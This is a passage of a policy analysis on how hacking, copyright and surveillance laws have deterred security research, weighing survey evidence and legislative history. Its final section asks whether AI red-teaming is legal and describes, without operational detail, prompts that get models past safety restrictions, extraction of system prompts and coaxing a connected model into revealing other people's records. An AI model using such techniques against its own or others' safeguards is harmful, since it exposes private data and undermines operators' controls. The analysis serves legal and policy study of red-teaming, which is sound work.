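Police have used the powers sparingly. They made seven requests in 2018–19, according to the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. They made 58 in 2024–25, of which 23 concerned homicide and related offenses and two concerned terrorism. These totals exclude ASIO. In November 2026 a Home Affairs official, Andrew Warnes, told Canadian senators studying a similar bill that Australia had never issued a capability notice and that 99% of all notices had been voluntary. He also said the system had helped to identify unknown child victims of alleged sexual offenses (Bronskill, 2026, *Australian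 'lawful access' system relies on co-operation, official tells senators*). A company may agree to a request more readily if it knows that an order could follow, so the high voluntary share does not show that the compulsory powers are unnecessary.

Businesses reported losses from the law before police had used it to force anyone to act. Fastmail, an email company in Melbourne, told Parliament in 2019 that some customers had left, citing the law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said foreign companies and governments no longer felt comfortable storing data in Australia. The Internet Society, which campaigns for encryption, commissioned a study and announced that the Act posed long-term risks to the economy. An association of Australian IT professionals helped with a survey for the study, according to ITPA's *The Economic Impact of Laws that Weaken Encryption*.

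All these reports came from opponents of the law or from companies that stood to lose from it, and none shows how much business the country lost. Still, a customer abroad can't tell whether a company has received a notice, so the company can lose a sale over the mere possibility of one.

James Renwick, then the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, conducted the first major official review in 2020. In *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)*, he concluded that nearly all of the Act was necessary or likely to be. But he considered it proportionate only if the government made several changes, above all letting an independent tribunal, rather than agency heads and the Attorney-General, approve compulsory notices. He also wanted clearer definitions, including that of "systemic weakness", and the same powers for anti-corruption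 agencies.

In December 2021, the Australian Parliament's intelligence committee, the PJCIS, made 29 recommendations and advised keeping the powers with more safeguards, according to its *Review of TOLA Assistance and Access Regime*. One recommendation was for a regular public survey of the Act's economic effects, starting three years later. Techdirt's *Australian Government Reviews Its Encryption-Breaking Law, Says It's Cool And Good* objected that companies would keep losing customers in the meantime.

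Oversight of the powers has found minor faults. *Ombudsman Oversight of Covert Electronic Surveillance* (Anderson, 2025) reported no serious or systemic breaches. But police in Western Australia couldn't adequately show that they had considered whether their requests were reasonable and proportionate, and the federal police's handwritten notes on the decision to issue two compulsory notices had no name or signature.

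Renwick's main recommendations had not become law when Home Affairs published its report in 2026. Agency heads and the Attorney-General still issued the compulsory notices, and anti-corruption agencies still couldn't use the powers. A company that receives a proposed capability notice can ask for a retired judge and a technical expert to assess it, and can challenge a compulsory notice in court, but no independent body has to approve a notice before it takes effect.

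## How strong is the evidence that these laws deterred research?

Legal threats have stopped some security work, as when the MIT students canceled their talk on Boston's fare cards, but individual cases can't show how common the problem is. Surveys suggest that a sizable minority of security researchers have avoided a product or changed a project for legal reasons. The surveys are small, though, and relied on volunteers. None measured how many flaws went unfound as a result.

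### Why deterrence is hard to measure

A project that a researcher never starts produces no paper, flaw report or court record. Threats often go unrecorded too, because many recipients give in without telling anyone. Pisaniello and colleagues describe lawyers and other advisers who had helped hundreds of researchers but still felt they lacked a complete picture.

Asking researchers directly has its own problems. If a researcher decides not to test an insulin pump that is expensive, hard to open and sold by a company known for suing, she may not know whether she would have tested it without the legal risk. A survey about threats could also overstate the problem, since people who have received threats are probably more likely to answer, or understate it, because people driven out of the field by a threat may never see the survey.

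The strength of the evidence also depends on what researchers were asked. Those who worry about the law may continue their work anyway, so worry is weak evidence of lost research. Researchers' reports that they dropped a project are stronger evidence.

### Asking companies for permission

The most careful study, *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017), looked at both companies and researchers. It first tested whether researchers worried about legal risk could get permission by asking for it. Two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, emailed 75 makers of consumer software and electronics, such as printers, drones and smart home devices. Each email asked for permission to look for flaws in one of the company's products, which it named.

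Only 36 companies replied, and 15 gave permission. Two of the 15 set no conditions, while four wanted editorial control over what the researcher published. Academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, and independent researchers from 2 of 20. These totals exclude 16 companies that may never have seen the request and six that stopped corresponding, mostly because they wanted a phone call and the study allowed only written contact. Counting every company would widen the relative gap, to 13 of 38 against 2 of 37.

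With only two people in each group, the gap may partly reflect differences between the individuals. Companies that didn't reply also weren't threatening to sue. A company's lawyer has little reason to give up legal rights at a stranger's request, and many of these companies might never have sued anyone. The study shows that asking permission usually fails, especially for people without a university's backing, but it doesn't show that the refusals stopped any research.

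### The 2017 survey

For the second part of the study, the team invited 1,369 people who had taken part in mailing lists about security flaws to fill in a survey. They received 110 usable responses, or 8%:

- 22% had received a legal threat over their research.
- 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target.
- About a quarter had changed or abandoned a project because they feared legal action.
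- Two people had been defendants in court.

To avoid leading respondents, the team first asked about legal concerns alongside four other possible obstacles, such as a lack of computing power. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree that legal concerns had put them off a target as to say the same of the average other obstacle, but they were also slightly more likely to strongly disagree. Legal risk seems to matter a great deal to some researchers and hardly at all to others.

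Some of the comments describe losses that no public record would show. One researcher "sat on a vuln for a decade", and another destroyed their notes. More than 15 people said they had stopped researching certain targets.

The low response rate is the main weakness. If nobody who ignored the invitation had ever received a threat, the share who had been threatened would be 24 of 1,369, or less than 2%. That is unlikely, but the true share could be well below 22%. Some answers also seem inconsistent. A quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action also said legal concerns had kept them away from a target.

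### Other surveys and interviews

*Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016) reports a higher figure. A working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, surveyed 414 researchers for it. When asked what made them hesitate to report a flaw, 60% selected the threat of legal action.

In the same survey, 92% said they normally reported flaws to the company or through an intermediary, and only 4% normally told nobody, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that 60% of researchers were deterred. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might change how people disclose. The survey question concerned flaws that people had already found, so it couldn't measure research that was never started. The group recruited respondents through the press, social media and personal contacts, and warned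 that they probably had more experience of reporting flaws than most researchers.

In Britain, most of the figures come from the CyberUp Campaign, which wants a statutory defense added to the Computer Misuse Act. *Time for reform?* (2020), by the campaign and the trade association techUK, surveyed 46 respondents, recruited mainly through the two groups' own newsletters, mailing lists and social media. Among the individual researchers, 80% had worried about breaking the law, 58% said the Act had been a barrier to their own or colleagues' work, and 23% believed it had kept them from preventing harm.

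In the same survey, the campaign also asked which of eight common activities broke the Act. For port scanning, 38% said it did and 44% said it didn't. This result is more useful because a wish for reform can't easily explain the split. It is fairly good evidence that professionals don't know where the legal limits are.

CyberUp Campaign's *Bringing the UK's cyber laws into the 21st century* (2023) had 79 respondents, but far fewer answered the important questions. Its finding that 71% of threat intelligence researchers were concerned about accidentally breaking the Act comes from 10 of 14 people, including those concerned only "occasionally". Three of 17 respondents said they had lost 50 or more employees to foreign competitors. The campaign scaled this up to 16,850 jobs across the industry.

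Respondents also said they had abandoned or never started about a third of their threat intelligence investigations, and had halted over a third of their vulnerability research. These are the most direct estimates of lost work in any of the surveys, although they rely on the memories of a few people who mostly favor reform. The campaign then concluded that under a better law the benefits of vulnerability research would have been "at least three times as significant". This is a mistake, because if a law stops a third of the work, removing it would raise the total by only half.

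People often drop the caveats when they repeat such figures. CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) repeated the 71% to Parliament without the sample size. It also said that two-thirds of respondents to a government consultation believed the Act gave legitimate work too little protection. In 2023 the campaign had said that the same two-thirds either raised concerns about the protections or asked for them to be clarified.

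The journalists Dissent Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, recruited through their websites and social media. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. This doesn't show that threats have become more common since 2017, because the invitation said the survey was about threats and so may have attracted people who had received them. Among all respondents who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work, compared with 85% of researchers threatened by criminals. Legal threats may therefore be more effective. Fear of threats had affected the work of 44% of respondents, but that figure includes fear of threats from criminals.

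For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk in Britain or the United States, and eight professionals who support such researchers. The interviews covered 130 projects and incidents. Researchers described abandoning projects and hiding flaws they had found. Three said they had been offered large sums for their undisclosed flaws and their silence, according to *Above the Parapets*, disclose.io's summary of the study. The interviews are strong evidence of how fear of legal trouble changes researchers' decisions. But the study included only researchers who had faced legal risk, so it can't show what share of all researchers are affected, and it doesn't support disclose.io's claim that flaws are being hidden "at scale".

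The interviews also raise doubts about which laws are responsible. Researchers named contract law, especially websites' terms of service, far more often than any other legal risk, followed by the CFAA and then the DMCA. These fears overlap, because for years breaching a website's terms could also violate the CFAA. The questions in the 2017 and NTIA surveys covered legal action in general, so the results can't show how much research would resume if a legislature fixed only its hacking law.

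### A before-and-after comparison from biology

Unlike these surveys, a study of research on dangerous pathogens compares the research done before and after a law changed. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to people in the United States, and five people died. Congress responded with laws in 2001 and 2002 that required laboratories to register the most dangerous organisms and staff to pass security checks before handling them.

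Dias and colleagues (2010) measured how many research papers scientists published per million dollars of funding, before and after 2002. They looked at anthrax and Ebola, which the rules covered, and at *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules didn't cover, as a control. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, reports these averages:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, after divided by before |
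|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

The cost of a paper on *Klebsiella*, the control, also rose by half, so something besides the new rules was making research more expensive. Relative to the control, the cost of a paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

The rules probably explain part of what remains. Elizabeth Casman, who worked on the study, said some scientists reported that their work took twice as long because of the paperwork. Grant also reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that research money was going to guards, walls and security cameras. A virologist at an Army laboratory said new staff once needed about a month to get into the highest-security area, but now needed six to nine months just to enter the laboratory where they would train for it.

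But the anthrax letters also led the government to spend far more on research into such pathogens, and the control can't correct for that. When a field's budget suddenly grows, laboratories have to hire and train people before they publish, and some of the money may go to slower or costlier work. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had helped design the original rules, pointed out that the study didn't consider what kind of research the money bought. For instance, animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive. Universities had also begun charging more of their scientists' salaries to research grants.

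The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly after the rules took effect. New scientists also entered the field, although many soon left. The rules seem to have raised the cost of each paper, but the government was paying for many more papers. Independent security researchers have no such funding, so a similar burden might drive more of them away. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93% of pathogen researchers agreed that the government should regulate these organisms.

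### The skeptics' case

Skeptics can point out that researchers rarely end up in court. Two of the 110 people in the 2017 survey had, and disclose.io's archive lists only 75 confirmed threats. When researchers sought a DMCA exemption, the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, objected that they had put "very little in the record" to show that anyone was declining to do good-faith testing. It added that almost all software companies already had procedures for working with outside researchers.

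Security research has also flourished under these laws. As Gamero-Garrido and colleagues acknowledge, outside researchers find the vast majority of critical flaws. Many companies now publish rules for reporting flaws, and some pay for reports through bug bounty programs. Even *Security Research Threats*, a disclose.io page that collects cases of legal threats, advises that dealing with a company that has a large, well-managed program "will almost never lead to legal action".

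Some people who say the law deters research have an interest in saying so, including the security companies that belong to CyberUp. When the CyberUp Campaign launched its 2024 survey, it asked for "indisputable evidence" so that decision-makers would be "convinced of the necessity of this update". The survey deserves little trust because the campaign was seeking support for a conclusion it had already reached.

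Others accept that the DMCA does some harm but think its benefits outweigh it. Bruce Sunstein, an intellectual property lawyer, said in *Report Details DMCA Misuses* (Miller, 2006) that he wasn't worried about a chilling effect. He argued that for every story of abuse, digital locks and the DMCA had protected millions of legal downloads from illicit copying.

The small number of prosecutions is the weakest of these arguments, because deterrence itself keeps that number low. Prosecution is also serious for the few researchers who face it. According to disclose.io, more than one of the researchers Park and Thomas interviewed had gone to prison after a conviction that was later overturned.

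The argument about company programs is better, but it applies mainly to companies that welcome testers. Of the 53 companies in the permission study's main analysis, only 18 had a public policy on reporting flaws. One respondent to the 2017 survey avoided products "owned by companies who threaten security researchers". If many researchers do this, security research can keep growing overall while the most hostile companies' products go untested.

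The campaigners' self-interest is a good reason to ignore CyberUp's estimates of lost jobs and revenue. Self-interest is a weaker objection to the 2017 study, which academics conducted with money from the National Science Foundation and a private foundation. They too work in a field that these laws affect, however. The Business Software Alliance also has an interest, because its members would lose grounds for legal action if the exemptions grew.

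### Which claims hold up?

| Claim | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal risk has made some researchers drop useful work or hide flaws | Very high | Dozens of people have described doing so, in several independent studies |
| Many professionals are unsure what the law prohibits | High | They give conflicting answers about routine activities |
| A sizable minority of active researchers have avoided a target for legal reasons | Moderate | The best survey found 38%, but only 8% of those invited gave usable answers |
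| Independent researchers have a harder time than academics | Moderate | The gap in permissions was large, but only four researchers made the requests |
| Hacking and copyright laws deter more research than contracts do | Low | Researchers named contract law most often |
| These laws have made computers less secure overall | Low | Nobody knows how many flaws went unfound or how many attacks the laws prevented |

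Defenders of these laws have the same difficulty with evidence as their critics, because people who are deterred leave little record. Attackers who gave up for fear of prison are as hard to count as researchers who gave up for fear of a lawsuit, and attackers are less likely to answer a survey.

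## Was haste the cause of the harm?

Haste explains little of the harm that these laws did to researchers. Australia's encryption law took 79 days from introduction to royal assent, and the rush did cause some of its faults. But in 1998 the US Congress took 81 days to pass a carefully limited law protecting companies that shared information about the year 2000 computer bug. The DMCA, which President Clinton signed nine days after that law, did far more damage to security research, even though Congress had considered it for 15 months.

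### How each law passed

| Law | Trigger | Time from bill to enactment | Expert evidence heard | Warnings received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking law, 1984 | Break-ins by teenagers; the film *WarGames* | 80 days from House vote to signature | Several days of hearings | Danger to whistleblowers; too narrow for prosecutors |
| US hacking law, 1986 | Gaps in the 1984 law | 6 months | Three hearings; a survey of companies and agencies | Danger to whistleblowers |
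| UK Computer Misuse Act, 1990 | Failed prosecution over the Prestel break-in | Under 5 months from first debate | Year-long official study with about 100 submissions | Hackers reveal weak security |
| US DMCA, 1998 | Copyright treaties of 1996; fear of piracy | 15 months | Committee hearings; security researchers wrote in late | Danger to security testing |
| US Year 2000 Act, 1998 | Approach of January 1, 2000 | 81 days | Testimony from industry | First draft too narrow |
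| Australian Assistance and Access Act, 2018 | Police unable to read encrypted messages | 79 days | Consultation on a draft; committee inquiry | Danger to encryption |

The American hacking law began in near panic. In 1983 the "414 Gang", a group of Milwaukee teenagers, broke into a computer at a New York cancer hospital. They reached the radiation treatment records of 6,000 patients and could have altered the doses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986). The same year, President Reagan saw *WarGames*, in which a boy breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked his top general whether that could happen and was told a week later that it could, according to The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?* House members introduced six computer crime bills in 1983.

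Yet the law that Congress passed in 1984 was narrow. John Keeney, a senior Justice Department official, told a House subcommittee that it was "seriously defective" because it made prosecutors prove too much (Keeney, 1985). For a break-in at a government computer, for example, they apparently had to show that the intruder had affected the government's operations. Keeney conceded that the administration might share the blame, since it hadn't submitted its own bill in time for Congress to study it properly. Researchers were later troubled by excessive breadth, but in this case haste made the law too narrow.

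Keeney wanted simple trespass to be a crime, without prosecutors having to prove that the intruder took or used anything. He argued that the government had as much interest in punishing a curious hacker's "idle perusing" as in stopping someone from climbing fences to look around a military base.

Congress took more care in 1986. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" to protect people who open someone else's files by accident. It excused federal employees who exceeded their authorized access within their own department, partly because two senators were worried about whistleblowers. It also rejected the broadest possible law and limited this one mainly to government and bank computers and to crimes that crossed state lines. But the committee specified that merely looking at data counts as obtaining information, so loading a web page would later count too.

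Much of the trouble came from later amendments, above all the 1996 change that extended the law to almost every computer on the internet. One amendment, in 2001, was certainly rushed. It added a definition of "loss" that helps companies sue testers, and it was part of the USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed 45 days after the September 11 attacks.

Britain also moved quickly, but after a proper study. Robert Schifreen and Steve Gold had used other people's passwords to get into mailboxes on Prestel. Britain had no hacking offense, so prosecutors charged them under a forgery law. In April 1988 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that the forgery law didn't apply. The Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, spent a year consulting and published its conclusions in October 1989. *Revision of the Computer Misuse Act* (2004), the report of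 an inquiry by members of Parliament in the All Party Internet Group, described the pace as extremely rapid "for legislative matters".

The Law Commission usually attaches a draft bill to its reports but had no time to write one. The government had no room for a bill in its program, so Michael Colvin, a Conservative backbencher, introduced one himself. Hansard (1990), the official record of debates, gives his response to the argument that hackers do society a service by finding insecure systems. He said a company that needed this service could authorize the hacker to test its system. William Powell, a former criminal lawyer, added that he had never had the "cheek" to tell a judge that a burglar was performing a public service.

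Parliament therefore heard the case for testing without permission and rejected it. Colvin's answer depended on owners being willing to give permission, but few are. In the 2017 permission study, only 15 of the 75 companies agreed to a test. A few more months of debate in 1990 would not have produced that evidence.

The DMCA had the longest history. The Clinton administration proposed a ban on circumvention tools in a white paper in September 1995, and two treaties in December 1996 committed their members to protect digital locks. Members of Congress introduced a bill in the House in July 1997. Most security researchers seem to have noticed it only a year later, after it had passed the Senate. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, sent a warning to a mailing list on July 2, 1998, and wrote to congressional leaders at the end of the month. Within hours, 48 other experts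 agreed to sign his letter, which Computer underground Digest (1998) reprinted.

The letter's signers explained that researchers have to take apart infected programs to learn how a virus spreads, and break into networks to test whether they resist attack. The bill exempted some encryption research, but the signers pointed out that this was only one part of security research. They asked Congress to punish "inappropriate behavior and intent" instead of banning technology with many uses. Edward Felten, one of the signers, recalled that scientific societies sent two more letters, but that researchers "didn't have a seat at the table" (Techdirt's *DMCA As Censorship*).

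Congress added an exception for security testing before it passed the law, but testers found it hard to use. Some of the warnings also turned out to be wrong, which may help explain why legislators discounted them. Spafford (1998) predicted in *Important item for US subscribers!* that penetration testing (breaking into a system to check its defenses) would become illegal and that companies would have to "dumb down" their firewalls. The penetration testing and firewall industries both kept growing. According to EFF, Richard Clarke, the White House's head of cybersecurity, said in 2002 that many people hadn't realized the law could chill research on security flaws. However, the leaders of both parties in the House had received a letter about that risk.

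Australia provides the best evidence against haste. The government consulted on a draft of its encryption bill before introducing it on September 20, 2018, but the final two days were chaotic. A parliamentary committee made 17 recommendations on December 5. The next day, the last sitting day of the year, the government produced 173 amendments hours before the vote, according to New America's *Australian Parliament Rushed to Pass Its Encryption-Busting Bill Before the Year’s End* (2018). The opposition dropped its own amendments so that police would have the new powers over Christmas. Hastie (2019), who chaired the committee, told Parliament that the deadline had kept members from explaining what their recommendations were meant to achieve.

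The last-day amendments included the definition of "systemic weakness". Critics have disputed it ever since, and the official reviewer later wanted Parliament to clarify it. More time might have produced a clearer definition, but it probably wouldn't have settled the underlying dispute over whether companies should help police get around encryption at all.

Haste can't explain the harm from controls on encryption exports. In the 1990s officials applied old weapons rules to new software, and the harm grew because the government took years to change the rules. The 2013 controls on intrusion software offer some support for going slowly. The European Union adopted the agreed wording within a year, and its researchers had to comply with it. The United States asked for comments on a draft first and never put that version into force.

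### Other explanations

**Wording that ignores purpose.** The main hacking offenses in both countries, and the DMCA's ban on breaking locks, apply regardless of the person's reason. This is the most direct cause of the legal risk, but the people who chose this wording had time to think about it. Colvin thought it was impossible to distinguish a mischief-maker from a professional criminal, so he wanted Parliament to treat all hacking as serious. Requiring authorization didn't solve the problem, because the person who could grant it often had a flaw to hide.

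The meaning of "authorization" also became less clear over time. In 1986 most people who used someone else's computer had an account, and there was no public web. Even with longer hearings, Congress could not have considered whether breaking a website's terms should be a crime.

**Missing or unusable exceptions.** Britain's Act had no exception for research, while the DMCA had several. The DMCA's encryption exception didn't help Felten and Halderman when they studied the Sony BMG discs, because the hidden software didn't depend on encryption. Felten thought the exception's drafters hadn't consulted any researchers. The best evidence that exceptions matter is the broader exemption of 2015, which made much of the same research legal without changing the ban itself. A slower legislature might have written a better exception, but only if it had consulted the researchers who needed one.

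**Civil lawsuits.** Most of the well-known American threats against security researchers came from organizations whose products or systems had flaws, not from prosecutors. An industry group threatened Felten's team, and a public transit authority sued the MIT students. Companies could sue under the hacking law only from 1994, but they could sue under the DMCA from the start. Civil suits therefore explain much of the harm in the United States. But they aren't necessary for a law to deter researchers, because British researchers report being deterred by the Computer Misuse Act, which gives companies no right to sue for damages.

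Independent testers were absent from the drafting of the early hacking laws, and the evidence behind those laws came mostly from victims and the authorities. Congress relied on an American Bar Association survey in which more than half of the 283 organizations that responded had suffered computer crime. Colvin listed computer users, manufacturers and law enforcement agencies among those who had advised the Law Commission. Few people did independent testing in the 1980s, so lawmakers could hardly have invited many testers. By 1998 they could have, since 49 experts signed a letter at a few days' notice.

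This explanation fits more of the cases than haste does, and it helps explain why the DMCA's exceptions were so poor. When the United States added security specialists to its delegation on the intrusion software controls, the other countries agreed to exempt the reporting of flaws. But being heard does not guarantee success. Britain's Parliament knew the argument for outside testing and was unconvinced.

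The lack of a duty to review a law can explain why harm lasted, but not why it began. The Computer Misuse Act went 14 years before the All Party Internet Group examined it, and the group's test could find only gaps in the Act's coverage. On the advice of Lord Justice Buxton, who had worked on the Law Commission's report, the group looked for people who deserved punishment, and against whom there was enough evidence, but whom prosecutors couldn't charge under the Act. This test would have missed Daniel Cuthbert, a consultant convicted a year later for checking a charity website, because the Act did cover him.

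Congress ordered a report on the DMCA's encryption exception, but NTIA, one of the agencies preparing it, announced when it asked the public for evidence that it would not consider comments on security testing. Australia's hurried law had the strongest review provision. According to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security's *Review of the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act*, the last-minute amendments required the committee to begin a review by April 2019 and an independent monitor to begin another 18 months after the Act became law. Both reviews took place, but Parliament, which alone can amend the law, has not adopted the monitor's main recommendations.

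### A quick law that protected useful conduct

In 1998 many programs still stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. By sharing its results, a manufacturer that had tested a component could save thousands of customers from repeating the test. But companies told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that they were reluctant to share such information because someone might sue them if it proved wrong, according to the committee's *Investigating The Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

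The White House sent Congress a proposal in July, and Senator Robert Bennett introduced a bill on July 30. After several industries complained that the draft protected too little, legislators widened its protections, according to the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* (1998). FindLaw describes a "race against the clock" in which the House shelved its own bills, including one backed by 55 industry groups, and accepted the Senate's. Both chambers passed the Senate bill by unanimous consent.

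The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act (1998) made it harder to win a lawsuit over a false statement about Year 2000 readiness. Suppose a manufacturer told hospitals that its insulin pump would work in 2000, and the pump failed. A hospital that sued over the statement had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was material and that the manufacturer knew it was false, meant to mislead, or was reckless about the truth. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

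The Act's limits were as important as its protections:

- It protected information about the bug, so the hospital could still sue over the failure of the pump itself.
- It didn't cover sales pitches to consumers, and regulators could still enforce their rules.
- Competitors could share solutions without breaking antitrust law, but they could not fix prices or organize a boycott.
- It applied only to statements made by July 14, 2001.

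It is less clear how well the Act worked. Four months after Clinton signed it, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that companies were still disclosing little, mostly because they feared lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. The committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) was much more positive. It credited information sharing with contributing to the smooth transition, and said that nearly every business with a website linked to a statement about its readiness. But the committee's chairman had introduced the Act, and nobody had measured how much companies would have shared without it.

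The Act is good evidence that legislators can draft carefully in less than three months. They had a specific problem, knew when it would end, and listened to the people whose conduct they wanted to encourage. The Act is weaker evidence that hurried criminal laws are safe, because a mistake in a temporary shield against lawsuits might deprive some customers of compensation, but a mistake in a permanent criminal ban can put someone in prison. The companies that shaped the Act also had dozens of trade associations speaking for them, which independent researchers did not have.

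### The case for legislating early

Waiting also harms people. Colvin told Parliament that the British government had verified 270 cases of computer misuse over five years, of which only six reached court and three ended in convictions for fraud. In December 1989, someone mailed more than 20,000 computer users a disk that supposedly contained information about AIDS. The sender told them to send money to Panama, or the program would damage their computers' memory. Colvin said distributing such a disk was not an offense under existing law, so the police had to rely on a charge of extortion. Some critics wanted to first settle whether information could be property. Colvin replied that Parliament should not leave present wrongs unchecked "for 10 years" while it debated the question.

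He had a good case for acting but weak figures to show it was urgent. He estimated the annual cost of misuse at between £400 million and perhaps £2 billion, then conceded in the bill's final Commons debate that nobody could give a substantiated figure (Hansard). The number of prosecutions might also have been low because victims were reluctant to report break-ins, which he acknowledged many found embarrassing.

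An early law can last well if its wording is flexible. Only 8% of American households had a computer in 1984, and Berris calls Congress "prescient" for legislating when it did. Britain's Act deliberately left "computer" undefined. When the All Party Internet Group asked witnesses in 2004 for cases where this had caused difficulty, nobody could name one. Courts could apply the Act to mobile phones and routers without an amendment. But a flexible law also comes to cover conduct that its drafters never considered, as the American hacking law did when it reached ordinary websites.

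Some laws have real deadlines. In his September 1998 *Statement on Senate Action on Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Legislation*, Clinton (1998) urged Congress to finish the bill before the session ended. Even a better law would have been useless in the spring of 2000, because the date change would already have happened.

For most technologies there is no such date, and legislators face the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British academic David Collingridge. Early on, they can shape a technology but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and changing it is expensive. Export-grade encryption, which stayed in servers for 15 years after anyone needed it, shows how long an early mistake can last.

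A simple calculation helps to compare the costs. Suppose a law would prevent harm worth H each year, but the draft has a flaw that would cost F each year. Removing the flaw would delay the law by T years. If the legislature passes the flawed draft now, the flaw will last R years before someone repairs it. Acting now is better if

H × T > F × R

The first general DMCA exemption for security research came 17 years after the law. If a flaw would last that long, delaying a law by one year to remove it is worthwhile when the flaw does more than one-seventeenth (about 6%) as much harm each year as the law prevents. If the legislature could repair the flaw in two years, the same delay would be worthwhile only if the flaw did more than half as much harm as the law prevents. The speed of repair can therefore matter more than the speed of enactment. Britain's Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act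 less than five months after first debating it, but ministers took 35 years to promise a defense for researchers.

The calculation assumes that extra time would remove the flaw, but it often doesn't. Congress had three years after the white paper to write the DMCA, and its exceptions were still barely usable for researchers. The calculation also treats H as the same every year. If a single disaster during the delay could kill many people, as legislators writing frontier AI laws fear, even a short wait could do more harm than years of lost research. That is a strong reason to quickly pass the parts of a law that address the disaster, but a much weaker reason to leave out protection for testers, since Congress wrote protection for companies into the Year 2000 Act in 81 days.

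## Which existing laws already hinder AI red-teaming?

Typing a hostile prompt into a public chatbot probably doesn't violate US hacking law or section 1201. Terms of service are a bigger obstacle for outside testers, because a company can close a tester's account without going to court. Laws on child sexual abuse imagery are the clearest case where a safety test can be a serious crime. Britain has begun to create a defense for such tests.

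### Is a hostile prompt a form of hacking?

Suppose a tester opens an ordinary account with an AI company and, in violation of the company's terms, writes a prompt meant to get the model past its safety restrictions. Parts of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) clearly apply, because the company's server is a protected computer and the tester obtains information when the model answers. Whether she had authorization is harder to determine.

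There is a good argument that a red-teamer who sends a prohibited prompt through her own account has authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The company invites account holders to send prompts, and she uses the same text box as everyone else. Under *Van Buren*, a person can violate the CFAA by entering an area that is closed to her, but not by using an open one for a forbidden purpose. NTIA (2024) cited *Van Buren* and *Sandvig* when it warned against turning everyday disputes between online services and their users into possible crimes. It was interpreting section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but the same concern applies to the CFAA.

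The opposing argument is that the model's refusal is a closed gate and the prompt is a way around it. The strength of this argument depends on what the tester gets. If she persuades the model to write a racist joke, the joke didn't exist until the model wrote it, so it's hard to argue that she entered a closed area to get it. The argument is stronger if she extracts the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives its model, because that text is already stored and the company may have chosen to keep it from users. If the model is connected to customer records and she gets it to reveal someone else's, a court could easily compare that to opening a locked folder.

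Safety restrictions are also unreliable gates. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even without an attack. It is difficult to describe a gate as closed when ordinary requests often get through, though the restriction can still be evidence that a tester knew she lacked permission.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Longpre and colleagues warned that developers could use it to sue researchers who access a model in an unintended way, though they acknowledged that the legal analysis is complicated. In February 2024, OpenAI's lawyers accused the New York Times of hacking because of how the newspaper had tested its models for a copyright lawsuit. They made the accusation in a motion to dismiss parts of that lawsuit, not in a hacking claim. The accusation shows that a company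 may describe hostile prompts as hacking, but it's weak evidence that a court would agree.

The risk is higher once a company has told a tester to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. But it held that a company that kept accessing Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter had acted without authorization. The same court's later ruling in *hiQ* wouldn't clearly help an AI tester, because it concerned web pages that anyone could read without logging in. A tester may therefore take a greater legal risk by opening a second account after a suspension than by writing the prompt that got her suspended. She could argue that an automated suspension is less explicit than a cease-and-desist letter.

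The Department of Justice's charging policy gives AI testers uneven protection. Under the policy, prosecutors don't treat a mere breach of terms of service as a crime, which should protect many tests with hostile prompts. But the policy's protection for good-faith research covers only work on security flaws, so it might not apply to someone testing whether a model gives worse housing advice to Black users. In an April 2024 letter quoted by NTIA, the department's computer crime section wrote that independent research on AI systems, including research on bias, would "likely be essential to ensuring the integrity and safety" of those systems. It conceded, however, that the copyright exemption for security research might not cover work on bias and other harmful outputs. That exemption defines research in nearly the same way as the charging policy.

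British law may be stricter. Under the Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorized unless the person has consent to access "of the kind in question". A company could argue that it consented to ordinary conversations with its model but not to attempts to break the model's restrictions. The tester could answer that the company's terms regulate what she types, not which programs or data she may access. *Van Buren* doesn't bind British courts. The leaked plans for a new defense cover only scanning, which would not include prompting a model.

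Testers can avoid most of these questions by downloading a model and running it on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers favored Meta's Llama models partly for this reason. But many companies don't release their models for download, and a flaw in one model may not exist in another. A researcher who wants to know how a company's chatbot behaves has to test it on the company's servers.

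### The 2024 request for a copyright exemption

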